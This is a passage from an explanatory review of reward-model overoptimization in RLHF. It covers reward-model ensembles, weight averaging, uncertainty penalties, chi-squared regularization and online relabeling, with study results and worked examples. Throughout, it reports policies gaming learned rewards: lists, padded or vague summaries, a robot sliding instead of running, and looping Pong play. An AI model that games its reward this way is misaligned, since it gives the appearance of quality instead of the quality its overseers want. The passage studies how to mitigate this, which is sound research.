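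The researchers applied best-of-n with the 3-billion-parameter reward models and had a larger reward model compare the selected outputs with outputs from the base policy. The table shows how often the selected output won when the ensembles used the mean.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
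| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The mean usually did as well as or better than the cautious rules. For example, on summaries with the varied pretraining, the minimum won 88.3% of comparisons and the mean won 90.0%.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and revealed larger differences. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for assistant answers after the policy was trained against reward models with 220 million parameters.

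| KL penalty | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At the weakest penalty, varied pretraining prevented most of the collapse, though the score still fell from its peak. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, both kinds of ensemble kept improving as the penalty dropped to 0.01, but by then the single model's result had begun to fall.

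These scores probably overstate the ensembles' performance, because the larger reward model learned from the same comparisons and may share the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not trained on these comparisons. Ensembles still beat single models in this evaluation, but it showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores had.

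The researchers then looked for errors that ensembles failed to prevent, using 770-million-parameter reward models that had been pretrained differently. About 8% of the assistant answers in the comparisons were lists, and people chose these about as often as they rejected them. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of three of its five members. On the Reddit task, the average summary doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post, although people had only slightly preferred longer summaries.

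A third task rewarded news summaries for agreeing with their source. The policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every ensemble member rewarded such summaries, and ensembles improved the results only a little.

In each case, the policy had moved to outputs that every member of the ensemble overrated. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, five models that have all learned a slight preference for length may extend that preference in the same way to summaries twice as long.

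### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. Suppose each of k models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² · ( 1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k ).

If the models' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five models cuts the error variance to 20% of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5, five models cut it only to 60%, and a hundred models to 50.5%. In general, averaging k models whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ reduces variance as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models, a number that cannot exceed 1/ρ when the correlation is positive. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for an ensemble's accuracy.

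Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four automated judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If further judges were just as correlated, the calculated limit would be about 1.8, however many a developer added. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers had to use another learned judge in place of the true quality, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four members share.

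Disagreement among the members of an ensemble does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose every member scores answers in verse 5 points higher than equally good answers in prose. The members would give the same scores if verse really were 5 points better, so no calculation based on those scores alone can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as new human judgments or an automatic check of the answer.

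An ensemble's mean score can also be reliable when its members disagree strongly. If their errors are large but independent, most of the error cancels in the mean. The variance rule then rejects answers even though their mean scores are fairly accurate.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that adding reward models to an ensemble brings the optimized policy closer to the best one if each model is right on average. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

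### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of a single model to score an output. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less of both because their members share most of one network and differ only in a final layer or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. Earlier research found the adapters more effective against reward hacking.

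Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merge the ensemble's members into a single network in *WARM*. They fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons, varying the data order, the training settings and sometimes the starting checkpoint, and then average the copies' weights. The merged model takes no more computation to run than a single reward model.

Averaging the members' weights into one network fails when the members were trained separately from scratch, but copies of one pretrained model keep similar weights during fine-tuning. Over such small differences, a network's score changes almost linearly with its weights, so the averaged network's score is close to the average of the members' scores.

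The two methods differ in how they treat patterns that only some members have learned. In a simplified model of a two-layer network, Ramé and colleagues show that a pattern learned in a fraction p of the training runs is scaled by p when developers average the scores, but by p² when they average the networks' weights, because averaging the weights shrinks the pattern by a factor of p in each layer. A pattern learned in one run in five is therefore scaled by 0.2 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Weight averaging should therefore suppress memorized label mistakes, and in an experiment with 25% of the labels reversed, the averaged network memorized fewer of them.

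A pattern that every run learns has p = 1, so it keeps its full weight under either method. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each member relies mostly on length, the averaged network probably will too.

In summarization experiments, a policy trained on six merged reward models beat a policy trained on the best single one 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same language model that had labeled the training data, so this result does not measure errors in the labels. Merging ten models delayed the decline in quality further but did not raise peak quality. Two merged models did better than an ordinary ensemble of two. The researchers did not test a larger ordinary ensemble because of the cost, so the experiment does not show whether six merged models match six separate ones.

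A merged network gives only one score, so developers can no longer apply the minimum or variance rule, or use disagreement between members to choose which outputs people should label. The members must also share their architecture and pretraining, which rules out the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Ramé and colleagues reply that a plain average often does about as well as more cautious rules. That fits the best-of-n results, but in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs the variance rule had a clear advantage over the mean.

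### More varied ensembles and newer models

Pretraining a large language model five times would be very expensive, so developers can more easily get variety by combining existing models from different companies. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested such a mixture on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, judged each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes".

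The policy's accuracy rose at first. With longer training, it fell while the ensemble's reward kept increasing, as had happened with a single judge. Using models from different developers, with different pretraining, did not prevent overoptimization. But this test was harder than the earlier ones in some respects, because the judges were prompted general-purpose models rather than reward models trained on comparisons, and one of the four was the policy itself.

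Afrin and Shihab also tried judges from several families on GSM8K, with best-of-32 sampling from a very small language model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the test problems. The mean of five judges selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum and the variance rule for 10.8%, and the single judge that had looked best beforehand for 7.5%. With only 120 test problems, the differences between these methods could be due to chance. The gain from using all five judges over the average single judge was clearer, at 2.8 percentage points.

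In these newer experiments, ensembles help, but policies can still exploit errors that the members share. This supports Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion more than Coste and colleagues' hopeful one. The experiments do not show how large the benefit would be for trained reward models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

Choosing ensemble members that differ from one another may help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared language models on benchmarks with fixed answers. Ensembles chosen for diversity made fewer shared mistakes under majority vote. The effect was modest, partly because current language models are not very diverse.

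Developers can also vary the comparisons that each member learns from. McKinney and colleagues resampled them, but Coste and colleagues gave every member the full set because models trained on less data had higher losses and performed worse. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on labels from different groups of people, which could reduce a bias found in only one group.

But if all the labeled outputs come from the same base policy, no model in the ensemble has evidence about the outputs that only the optimized policy produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that ensembles cannot eliminate reward hacking without additional information about such outputs. Even one human comparison between the familiar answer and the bad answer that all five models scored 4 would reveal the mistake.

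## Penalties for uncertain rewards

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can show that a score is uncertain, but not when every model overrates the same answer. Developers can also calculate which scores the human comparisons in the training data determine well. The policy then trains on the learned reward minus a penalty that is larger where there is less evidence for the score, an approach researchers call pessimism.

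### Why a lower estimate helps

Suppose people rate answers directly. One answer has 10,000 ratings that average 1, and 1,000 other answers have one rating each. The other answers all have a true reward of 0, but every rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 1,000 single ratings will be about 3.2, so a developer who picks the answer with the highest average gets one with a true reward of 0.

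Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a rule that subtracts a margin from each average:

margin = √( 2 · log(4A/δ) / N ).

Here A is the number of options, N is the number of ratings for each option, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.05 for the well-tested answer and 4.8 for each of the others. The lower estimates are then 0.95 for the good answer and about −1.5 for the next highest.

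The proof assumes that every true reward lies within its margin of the measured average. The best option's true reward is then at most its lower estimate plus twice its margin. The chosen option has the highest lower estimate, and its true reward is at least that high. Its true reward therefore falls short of the best option's by at most twice the best option's margin. This bound does not depend on the other options' margins, so the data must cover the best option well but need not cover the bad ones.

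### The penalty for a linear reward

People can't rate every answer a language model could produce, so evidence about one answer has to carry over to similar ones. The simplest way to do this is with a linear reward, r = θ·f, where f is a list of numbers, called features, that describes the answer, and θ contains the weight of each feature. When two answers A and B are compared, the Bradley-Terry prediction depends only on θ·z, where z = f(A) − f(B).

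Suppose we change the best-fitting weights by a vector v. The predicted score difference in each comparison changes by v·z. If v·z is zero for every comparison, the loss stays the same, and the data cannot rule out the change. To measure how strongly the data resist a change, we add up the squares:

sum of (v·z)² = vᵀSv, where S = sum of z zᵀ.

Each outer product z zᵀ is a table of the products of all pairs of entries in z. We treat weights as plausible if vᵀSv is at most b², where b depends on how confident we want to be. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits how much a plausible change can alter the reward of an output with features f:

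|v·f| ≤ √(vᵀSv) · √(fᵀS⁻¹f) ≤ b · √(fᵀS⁻¹f).

The lowest plausible reward is therefore the learned reward minus b · √(fᵀS⁻¹f). The square root measures the uncertainty, and b sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose people have made 100 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit in accuracy and one comparison between answers that differ by one unit in humor. S has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is 1/√100 = 0.1 for one unit of accuracy and 1/√1 = 1 for one unit of humor. An answer with three units of humor has an uncertainty of 3. Another thousand comparisons about accuracy would not change the uncertainty about humor, but 99 more about humor would lower it to 0.1. A feature that never differs in any comparison has unlimited uncertainty. Researchers usually cap this uncertainty by adding a small number to each diagonal entry of S.

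*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this penalty with one refinement. Suppose all the answers people compared are equally polite and differ only in accuracy. The comparisons then give no information about the value of politeness, so the absolute score of every answer is completely uncertain. But this uncertainty does not affect a choice between two equally polite answers. The paper therefore subtracts the features of a reference answer from f before calculating the penalty, and suggests using the most common features in the data as the reference.

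Their theory also sets the size of b, which grows with the square root of the number of features. It must also be larger if true scores can be far apart, because when nearly everyone prefers A to B, another vote for A provides little information about how much better A is.

### Where optimizing the best fit fails

Zhu and colleagues proved that, in a case they constructed with four possible outputs, the policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. The pessimistic policy's shortfall, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

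More data may not help the best fit if they are the wrong data. If people add a million comparisons about accuracy to the example above, the weight on humor still depends on a single vote. If that vote was a mistake, the loss keeps falling as the weight moves further in the wrong direction, so the best fit puts the weight at the edge of the allowed range. A policy that maximizes this reward then chooses its level of humor based on that one vote. The pessimistic version subtracts b points for every unit of humor away from the reference, which can cancel the error.

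The guarantee requires the comparisons to give a good estimate of the value of the difference between the average features of a good policy's outputs and the reference. The comparisons don't need to include the good policy's exact outputs or cover bad policies at all. For example, if the good policy is more accurate than the reference but equally humorous, 100 comparisons about accuracy cover this difference well.

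The same guarantee holds for comparisons with any policy, not just the best one, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover. If the data cover only mediocre behavior, the guarantee ensures only mediocre performance. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For robots and games, the result still holds if the features are summed over each trajectory.

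### Using the last layer of a neural network

In its last step, a conventional reward model multiplies a list of numbers, the last-layer embedding, by a list of weights. The score is therefore linear in the embedding, though not in any features that developers know in advance. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) apply the linear formula to these embeddings. They argue that the embeddings generalize well because they come from pretraining on large amounts of text, while the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. Their proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

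The calculation needs only one reward model and adds little work for each response. But it replaces S with a matrix M that sums the outer products of the individual embeddings instead of their differences. The uncertainty is therefore low when a response resembles those that people saw, even if their choices didn't determine its score. If 100 comparisons all involve equally polite answers, M includes 200 examples of politeness. A fawning answer with three times as much politeness then gets an uncertainty of only about 0.2, although the comparisons contain no evidence about the value of politeness.

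The test of the estimate used a gold model of 13 billion parameters and a proxy and policy of 7 billion each. As training widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, the estimated uncertainty generally rose too. It tracked the gap about as well as the disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models did. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap much less closely, and on Reddit summaries it correlated negatively with the gap.

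Their training method, AdvPO, penalizes the policy's average behavior instead of each response. It finds the plausible weights that make the policy score worst relative to a set of acceptable reference responses, then improves the policy under those weights. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, one with a humor of +1 and one with −1. Penalizing each answer separately would subtract b from both scores. But an error in the weight on humor that raises one answer's score lowers the other's by the same amount, so it cannot inflate the average. AdvPO therefore subtracts nothing if the reference responses also average zero humor.

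In the gold-model test, the gold score fell during ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed high with AdvPO, which also kept the policy closer to its starting point. The researchers then trained on human preferences and judged the results with a combination of GPT-4 and human labels. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the method named first.

| Comparison | Assistant answers | Reddit summaries |
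|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 36 / 40 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Penalty on each response against ordinary PPO | 34 / 40 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO against penalty on each response | 36 / 40 / 25 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO against ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29 / 49 / 22 | 60 / 7 / 33 |

Part of AdvPO's advantage comes from its use of reference responses. On Reddit summaries, where the references were good, its lead over PPO shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO used them too. The method that penalizes each response separately did not use references, so its loss to AdvPO does not show how much its extra caution hurt performance.

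### Penalizing distance from the data

Developers can also be pessimistic without estimating the uncertainty of any score. They can penalize the policy for producing outputs much more often than the base policy did, as the KL penalty does. Huang, Block and colleagues replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence and maximize

average learned reward − (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π₀).

This objective is a lower estimate of the true reward. By the error bound given earlier, the learned reward overstates the policy's true performance by at most √((1 + χ²) · mean squared error). For any positive β, that is no more than

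(β/2) · (1 + χ²) + mean squared error / (2β).

Only the χ² term depends on the policy, so the penalized objective minus a constant is a lower bound on the average true reward. Raising the objective therefore raises the bound. KL divergence gives no such bound in general, because it can stay small while the reward model's error is large.

The two penalties lead to very different policies. With a KL penalty, an output's density ratio grows exponentially with its learned reward. With a chi-squared penalty, it grows only linearly:

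π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x,y) − c) / β),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares them in two separate cases with β = 0.5. In one, half of the base policy's answers are 1 point better than the rest. The other is the earlier example of overrated verse.

| Higher-scoring answers | Base policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common answers, 1 point higher | 50% | 88% | 100% |
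| Rare verse, 5 points higher | 0.1% | 96% | 1.1% |

The chi-squared penalty allows the common improvement in full and almost completely blocks the rare error. But it would block the verse just as much if verse really were 5 points better. A distance penalty treats equally rare outputs alike, whereas the linear formula gives a rare output low uncertainty if people have often judged outputs with the same features.

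The chi-squared penalty also makes it possible to draw more samples without optimizing harder, unlike best-of-n sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues designed a sampling method, Inference-Time Pessimism, in which β sets the strength of optimization and more samples only bring the result closer to the intended distribution. They proved that its performance does not decline with more samples and reaches the best level their theory allows.

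When an agent acts over many steps, a penalty on changes in its actions can miss large changes in the situations it reaches. A driver who turns the wheel slightly more than usual at one bend, for example, may run off the road. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, which describes how often the agent reaches each situation. It proves that optimizing a faulty reward with a chi-squared penalty on this measure can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

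In every environment the paper tested, occupancy penalties led to a higher true reward than penalties on actions. Chi-squared divergence often did better than KL divergence and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The occupancy measure is hard to calculate, so the researchers trained a discriminator network to estimate the divergence. Errors in that network could make the penalty less effective.

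Developers can also introduce pessimism when they fit the reward. Chen and colleagues describe a method that, among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, favors those with the smallest predicted gain from optimization. When the policy learns directly from comparisons, this amounts to adding a term to the DPO loss that keeps a chosen set of responses likely. In the earlier example with three responses, the term raises the loss for a policy that gives almost only the unjudged response C, if A and B are in the chosen set.

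### Can the uncertainty estimates be trusted?

A penalty based on uncertainty protects the policy only if the estimate is high where the reward model is wrong. The linear formula's estimate can be low there because the formula assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true reward. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to x² between 0 and 1, the line is off by about 6 at x = 3. With more data from the same range, the formula's uncertainty at x = 3 would shrink toward zero, but the error would remain. A last-layer estimate can also fail if the network maps a bad answer to nearly the same embedding as familiar good answers, because no formula based on the embedding can then distinguish them.

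The broadest recent comparison is *RewardUQ* (2026), which tested a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, a linear last layer with a penalty based on feature differences, and two kinds of ensemble. The researchers trained reward models on up to 273,000 preference comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard test set. For two models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the predicted probabilities differed from people's actual choices by less than 10 percentage points on average for every method. The upper and lower bounds on these probabilities missed the actual frequencies by less than 1 point on average.

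The result for the bounds is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure penalizes bounds that are too narrow but not bounds that are too wide. A model that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore also used a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. The linear last layer did best in most settings, but not all. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

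RewardBench differs from the training data, so this is some evidence about unfamiliar answers. But nobody had optimized those answers against the reward models being tested. The study deliberately left out reinforcement learning, which would push a policy toward answers with high scores and wrongly low uncertainty.

A statistical guarantee doesn't solve this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of each score's uncertainty range using held-out data. Suppose developers have 999 held-out responses with known rewards and want ranges that contain the true reward 90% of the time. They calculate how wide each response's range must be to include its known reward, sort these widths from smallest to largest, and use the 900th. The width needed for a new response from the same source is equally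 likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the chosen width is enough at least 90% of the time. This argument fails if the new response comes from a policy that has changed, and Pan and colleagues expect policies to leave the reward model's training distribution.

Their method uses the ranges to reduce the influence of uncertain scores instead of subtracting a penalty. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, one wrongly high score can make training discourage a good answer. This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. In the researchers' illustration, a helpful answer scores 8 and a padded answer wrongly scores 20, which raises the average of the four answers to 9. The helpful answer then gets −0.15 and the padded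 one +1.66, so training makes the helpful answer less likely. The researchers report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three data sets, so imperfect estimates can still be useful.

Overestimating uncertainty is also harmful. If developers tied the ensemble's variance penalty to the KL penalty, as Hahami and colleagues suggest, the small β of 0.01 from Coste and colleagues' experiments would give λ = 50. An answer would then lose 4.5 points if the ensemble's scores for it had a standard deviation of only 0.3. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that calibration becomes essential at this setting, and point out that the usual training labels make calibration worse, because a choice that 51% of people would make gets the same label as one that 99% would make.

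### An agent for which everything is uncertain

An agent trained from scratch may start where nearly every score is uncertain. Suppose a simulated robot learning to run can try three behaviors. The reward model scores two accurately but badly overrates the third, sliding.

| Behavior | True reward | Learned reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying still | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Taking a clumsy step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
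| Sliding on its back | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The penalty is b times the uncertainty. The robot prefers a clumsy step to lying still only if b is below 0.4, and prefers lying still to sliding only if b is above 2. No value of b meets both conditions, so the robot learns to lie still under a strong penalty and to slide under a weak one. If the uncertainty of sliding were 10 instead of 2, any b between about 0.32 and 0.4 would make the clumsy step the best option. The penalty can therefore work here only if the uncertainty estimates closely match the actual errors, and this region has almost no data to check them against.

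If the scores for all of the agent's early attempts are equally uncertain, the penalty lowers them all by the same amount. It doesn't change which attempts the agent prefers, so the agent learns from the same errors as it would without the penalty. Reducing the influence of uncertain scores, as Pan and colleagues do, would probably just slow learning.

Chen and colleagues describe a pessimistic method for tasks with many steps, in which the agent knows the rewards but has to learn from a fixed data set how its actions change the environment. The method assigns a value of zero, the lowest possible, to any action that the data don't include for a given state. The agent can then avoid such actions in states that appear in the data, but in any other state every action has a value of zero, so the method gives it no basis for choosing among them.

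Zhu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the policy with the highest penalized reward, wherever the agent starts, and assumes that training finds that policy. If the comparisons come from a skilled robot, the data cover good running well, and the best policy under the penalized reward runs well. A robot that starts with random movements still has to discover that policy by trial and error. The penalty could help if uncertainty falls gradually as the robot's movements become more like those in the data, because each improvement would then earn more reward. If the comparisons come only from clumsy robots, the reward for good running may be so uncertain that the penalized reward favors clumsy movement.

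A chi-squared penalty would pull a from-scratch agent toward the data much harder. For the agent that writes 100 random tokens, 1 + χ² is at least 10¹³⁰, so the penalty would exceed 10¹²³ points even with β at one in a million. That would outweigh any learned reward, and the agent would have to imitate the base policy before the reward had any influence. Zhang, Ton and colleagues did not face this problem because their policies started as fine-tuned language models.

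## Collecting new labels on what the agent now does

Developers can ask people to judge the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model on those judgments, a method called online relabeling. Unlike uncertainty penalties, this adds training data that cover those outputs, so retraining can correct the scores that the policy has begun to exploit.

### The loop, step by step

One round has four steps:

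1. Sample pairs of outputs from the current policy.
2. Ask people which output in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Optimize the policy against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

The length of a round varies widely. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at the same time. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of Anthropic's early assistant and of Llama 2 typically completed a round each week, with crowdworkers talking to the newest models.

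In the earlier example, the reward model overrates answers in verse by 5 points. A round of new labels can correct this error only if it includes pairs with one answer in verse and one in prose. The table shows how many of these mixed pairs to expect as the policy drifts toward verse. The policy reaches the verse shares of 13% and 96% with KL penalties of β = 1 and β = 0.5, respectively.

| Share of verse in the policy's answers | Mixed pairs per 1,000 |
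|---|---|
| 0.1% (base policy) | 2 |
| 13% | 226 |
| 96% | 77 |
| 100% | 0 |

Retraining on 226 mixed pairs lowers the scores for verse. If there are only two mixed pairs, developers could easily miss the error by chance. If there are none, they cannot detect it from the policy's own outputs, so they have to relabel before the mixed pairs run out or bring in outputs from another source.

### Labels gathered once and labels gathered throughout

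To test the value of continued labeling, Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their method in which a program supplied all the labels at the beginning of training, 700 for each simulated robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. The agents did poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes produced bizarre behavior. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same sequence of moves in endless volleys.

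This test was harsher than a single round with a language model would be, because a language model's base policy already writes fluent answers. Here the early labels came from agents that had barely begun to learn, so the reward model had to extrapolate from clumsy play to skilled play.

The full method also collected more labels early in training than later. The labeling rate fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the method collected about as many labels between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 10 million and 20 million. This gave the agent a usable reward from the start and still left labels for the new situations it reached later. Human contractors followed the schedule only roughly, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that uneven labeling sometimes concentrated the labels in a narrow range of behavior.

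Anthropic's researchers applied the loop to language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and mixed the new comparisons with the old. They then trained new reward models and policies on the mixture and repeated the process. They hoped an optimized policy would supply the high-scoring answers their data lacked.

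Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained without updated labels, but the new policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons from the original data. The other used the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original data, best-of-n sampling and the updated policies. With all other settings the same, crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

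The gain therefore came from which outputs people compared, not how many. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the updated policies, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which also produces better answers without changing the policy.

### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much relabeling should help. In a single round, a policy that moves a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, reaches a gold score of d · (a − b · log d). Suppose developers divide the same distance into k rounds of length d/k and train a new reward model for each. One round then adds

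(d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)),

and all k rounds together give

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

The gain from relabeling is therefore b · d · log k. Relabeling helps because the curve is steepest at the beginning, and each new reward model lets the policy start there again.

In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score in a single round peaks at 1.4, at a distance of 7.4 nats. Covering the same distance in two rounds would raise the score to 2.3, and in four rounds to 3.2. Relabeling leaves the coefficient *a* unchanged, so it would not reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to random noise in the reward model.

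The prediction assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round. That is doubtful, because later rounds compare better answers, which Bai and colleagues' reward model ranked less accurately. A growing collection of labels, however, could reduce *b*. The prediction also assumes that the distances add up, so that four rounds of length 1 take the policy to a distance of 4. Gao and colleagues base this on their training runs, in which the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

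The formula cannot hold for every number of rounds. In the example, it implies that dividing the distance into 1,000 rounds would add more than 9 standard deviations to the gold score, although each round would hardly change the policy. Gao and colleagues expect their curve to break down below some minimum distance, which they did not measure.

The length of each round also matters. If each of the k rounds covers as much distance as a single round would have, the formula gives a total of k times that single round's result. Four rounds would therefore quadruple the gain if each stopped at the peak, or quadruple the loss if each ended below its starting point.

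### Four rounds with a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds. Their policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, and most of their proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

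The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Newest only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Using all labels worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest model, mean or minimum of all models, or averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller models |
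| Starting point of the policy | Base policy, previous policy, or a mixture of their weights | The base policy was most robust |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances with every way of combining the labels, as long as the policy restarted from the base policy. This was true even of the reward models trained only on the newest labels. They had no more comparisons than the first reward model, so their advantage must come from which answers the gold model had labeled.

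Training on the labels from all rounds gave a further advantage, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, it also used four times as many comparisons as training on the newest labels alone, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels reduce overoptimization. The number of comparisons probably explains much of the advantage, because a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels alone.

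Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover. Each round was long enough for the policy to overoptimize, so the next round started from a damaged policy. The policy's answers had also become less varied, which left later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. When every round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Mixing the previous policy's weights with those of its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the most damaged runs still did not recover.

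Restarting from the base policy avoids this damage, but it discards what the policy had learned and limits how far it can eventually move. The reward model must guide a new policy through every stage again, which may be another reason keeping the labels from all rounds helps.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth, whichever options the researchers chose. The first reward model was probably weak because it was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, so later rounds could help more than they would have for a developer with a large data set.

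These results neither confirm nor refute the prediction of b · d · log k, because the formula describes a policy that continues from round to round and covers only part of the distance each time. Wolf and colleagues trained their continuing policies for the full 6,000 steps in every round, and the policies that did better were restarted instead of continued. The collapse of the continuing policies does fit the formula's implication that repeating an overlong round multiplies the loss.

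Increasing the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters changed one of the comparisons. Taking the mean or the minimum of the reward models from all rounds worked substantially better than before, and came close to using a single model trained on all the labels. Unlike the ensembles in the earlier experiments, these had members trained on the outputs of different policies.

### Choosing which pairs to label

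Wolf and colleagues labeled whatever pairs the policy produced. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead chose pairs by how informative their labels would be, and measured how many labels this saved. They started with a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. To label the pairs, they replaced people with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

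The researchers compared four methods:

- **Offline:** Collect all the labels on the starting policy's answers, then train one reward model and one policy.
- **Periodic:** After every 25,600 labels, train a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far, and use that policy to produce the next pairs.
- **Online:** After every 64 labels, make a small update to the existing reward model and policy.
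- **Information-directed:** Update in the same way, but ask about the pairs on which the reward model is most uncertain.

For each prompt, the information-directed method samples 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. For each pair, one hundred small networks attached to the same language model each predict the probability that the judge will prefer one response to the other. The method sends the judge the pair whose predicted probabilities have the highest variance.

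If all 100 networks give a probability of 50%, the variance is zero, and another label would add little information. If half of them give 10% and the other half 90%, the variance is 0.16, and the judge's choice is evidence about which half is right. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

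Information-directed labeling needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's result with 200,000. The periodic and online methods also beat the offline one, so the savings came partly from keeping the labels up to date and partly from choosing the pairs well.

With frequent updates, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. These methods raise or lower the probability of a response according to its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. If a response has a predicted 60% chance of winning, it gets +0.1 and the other gets −0.1. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to both, so that training raises the probability of good responses slightly more than it lowers that of bad ones. This prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

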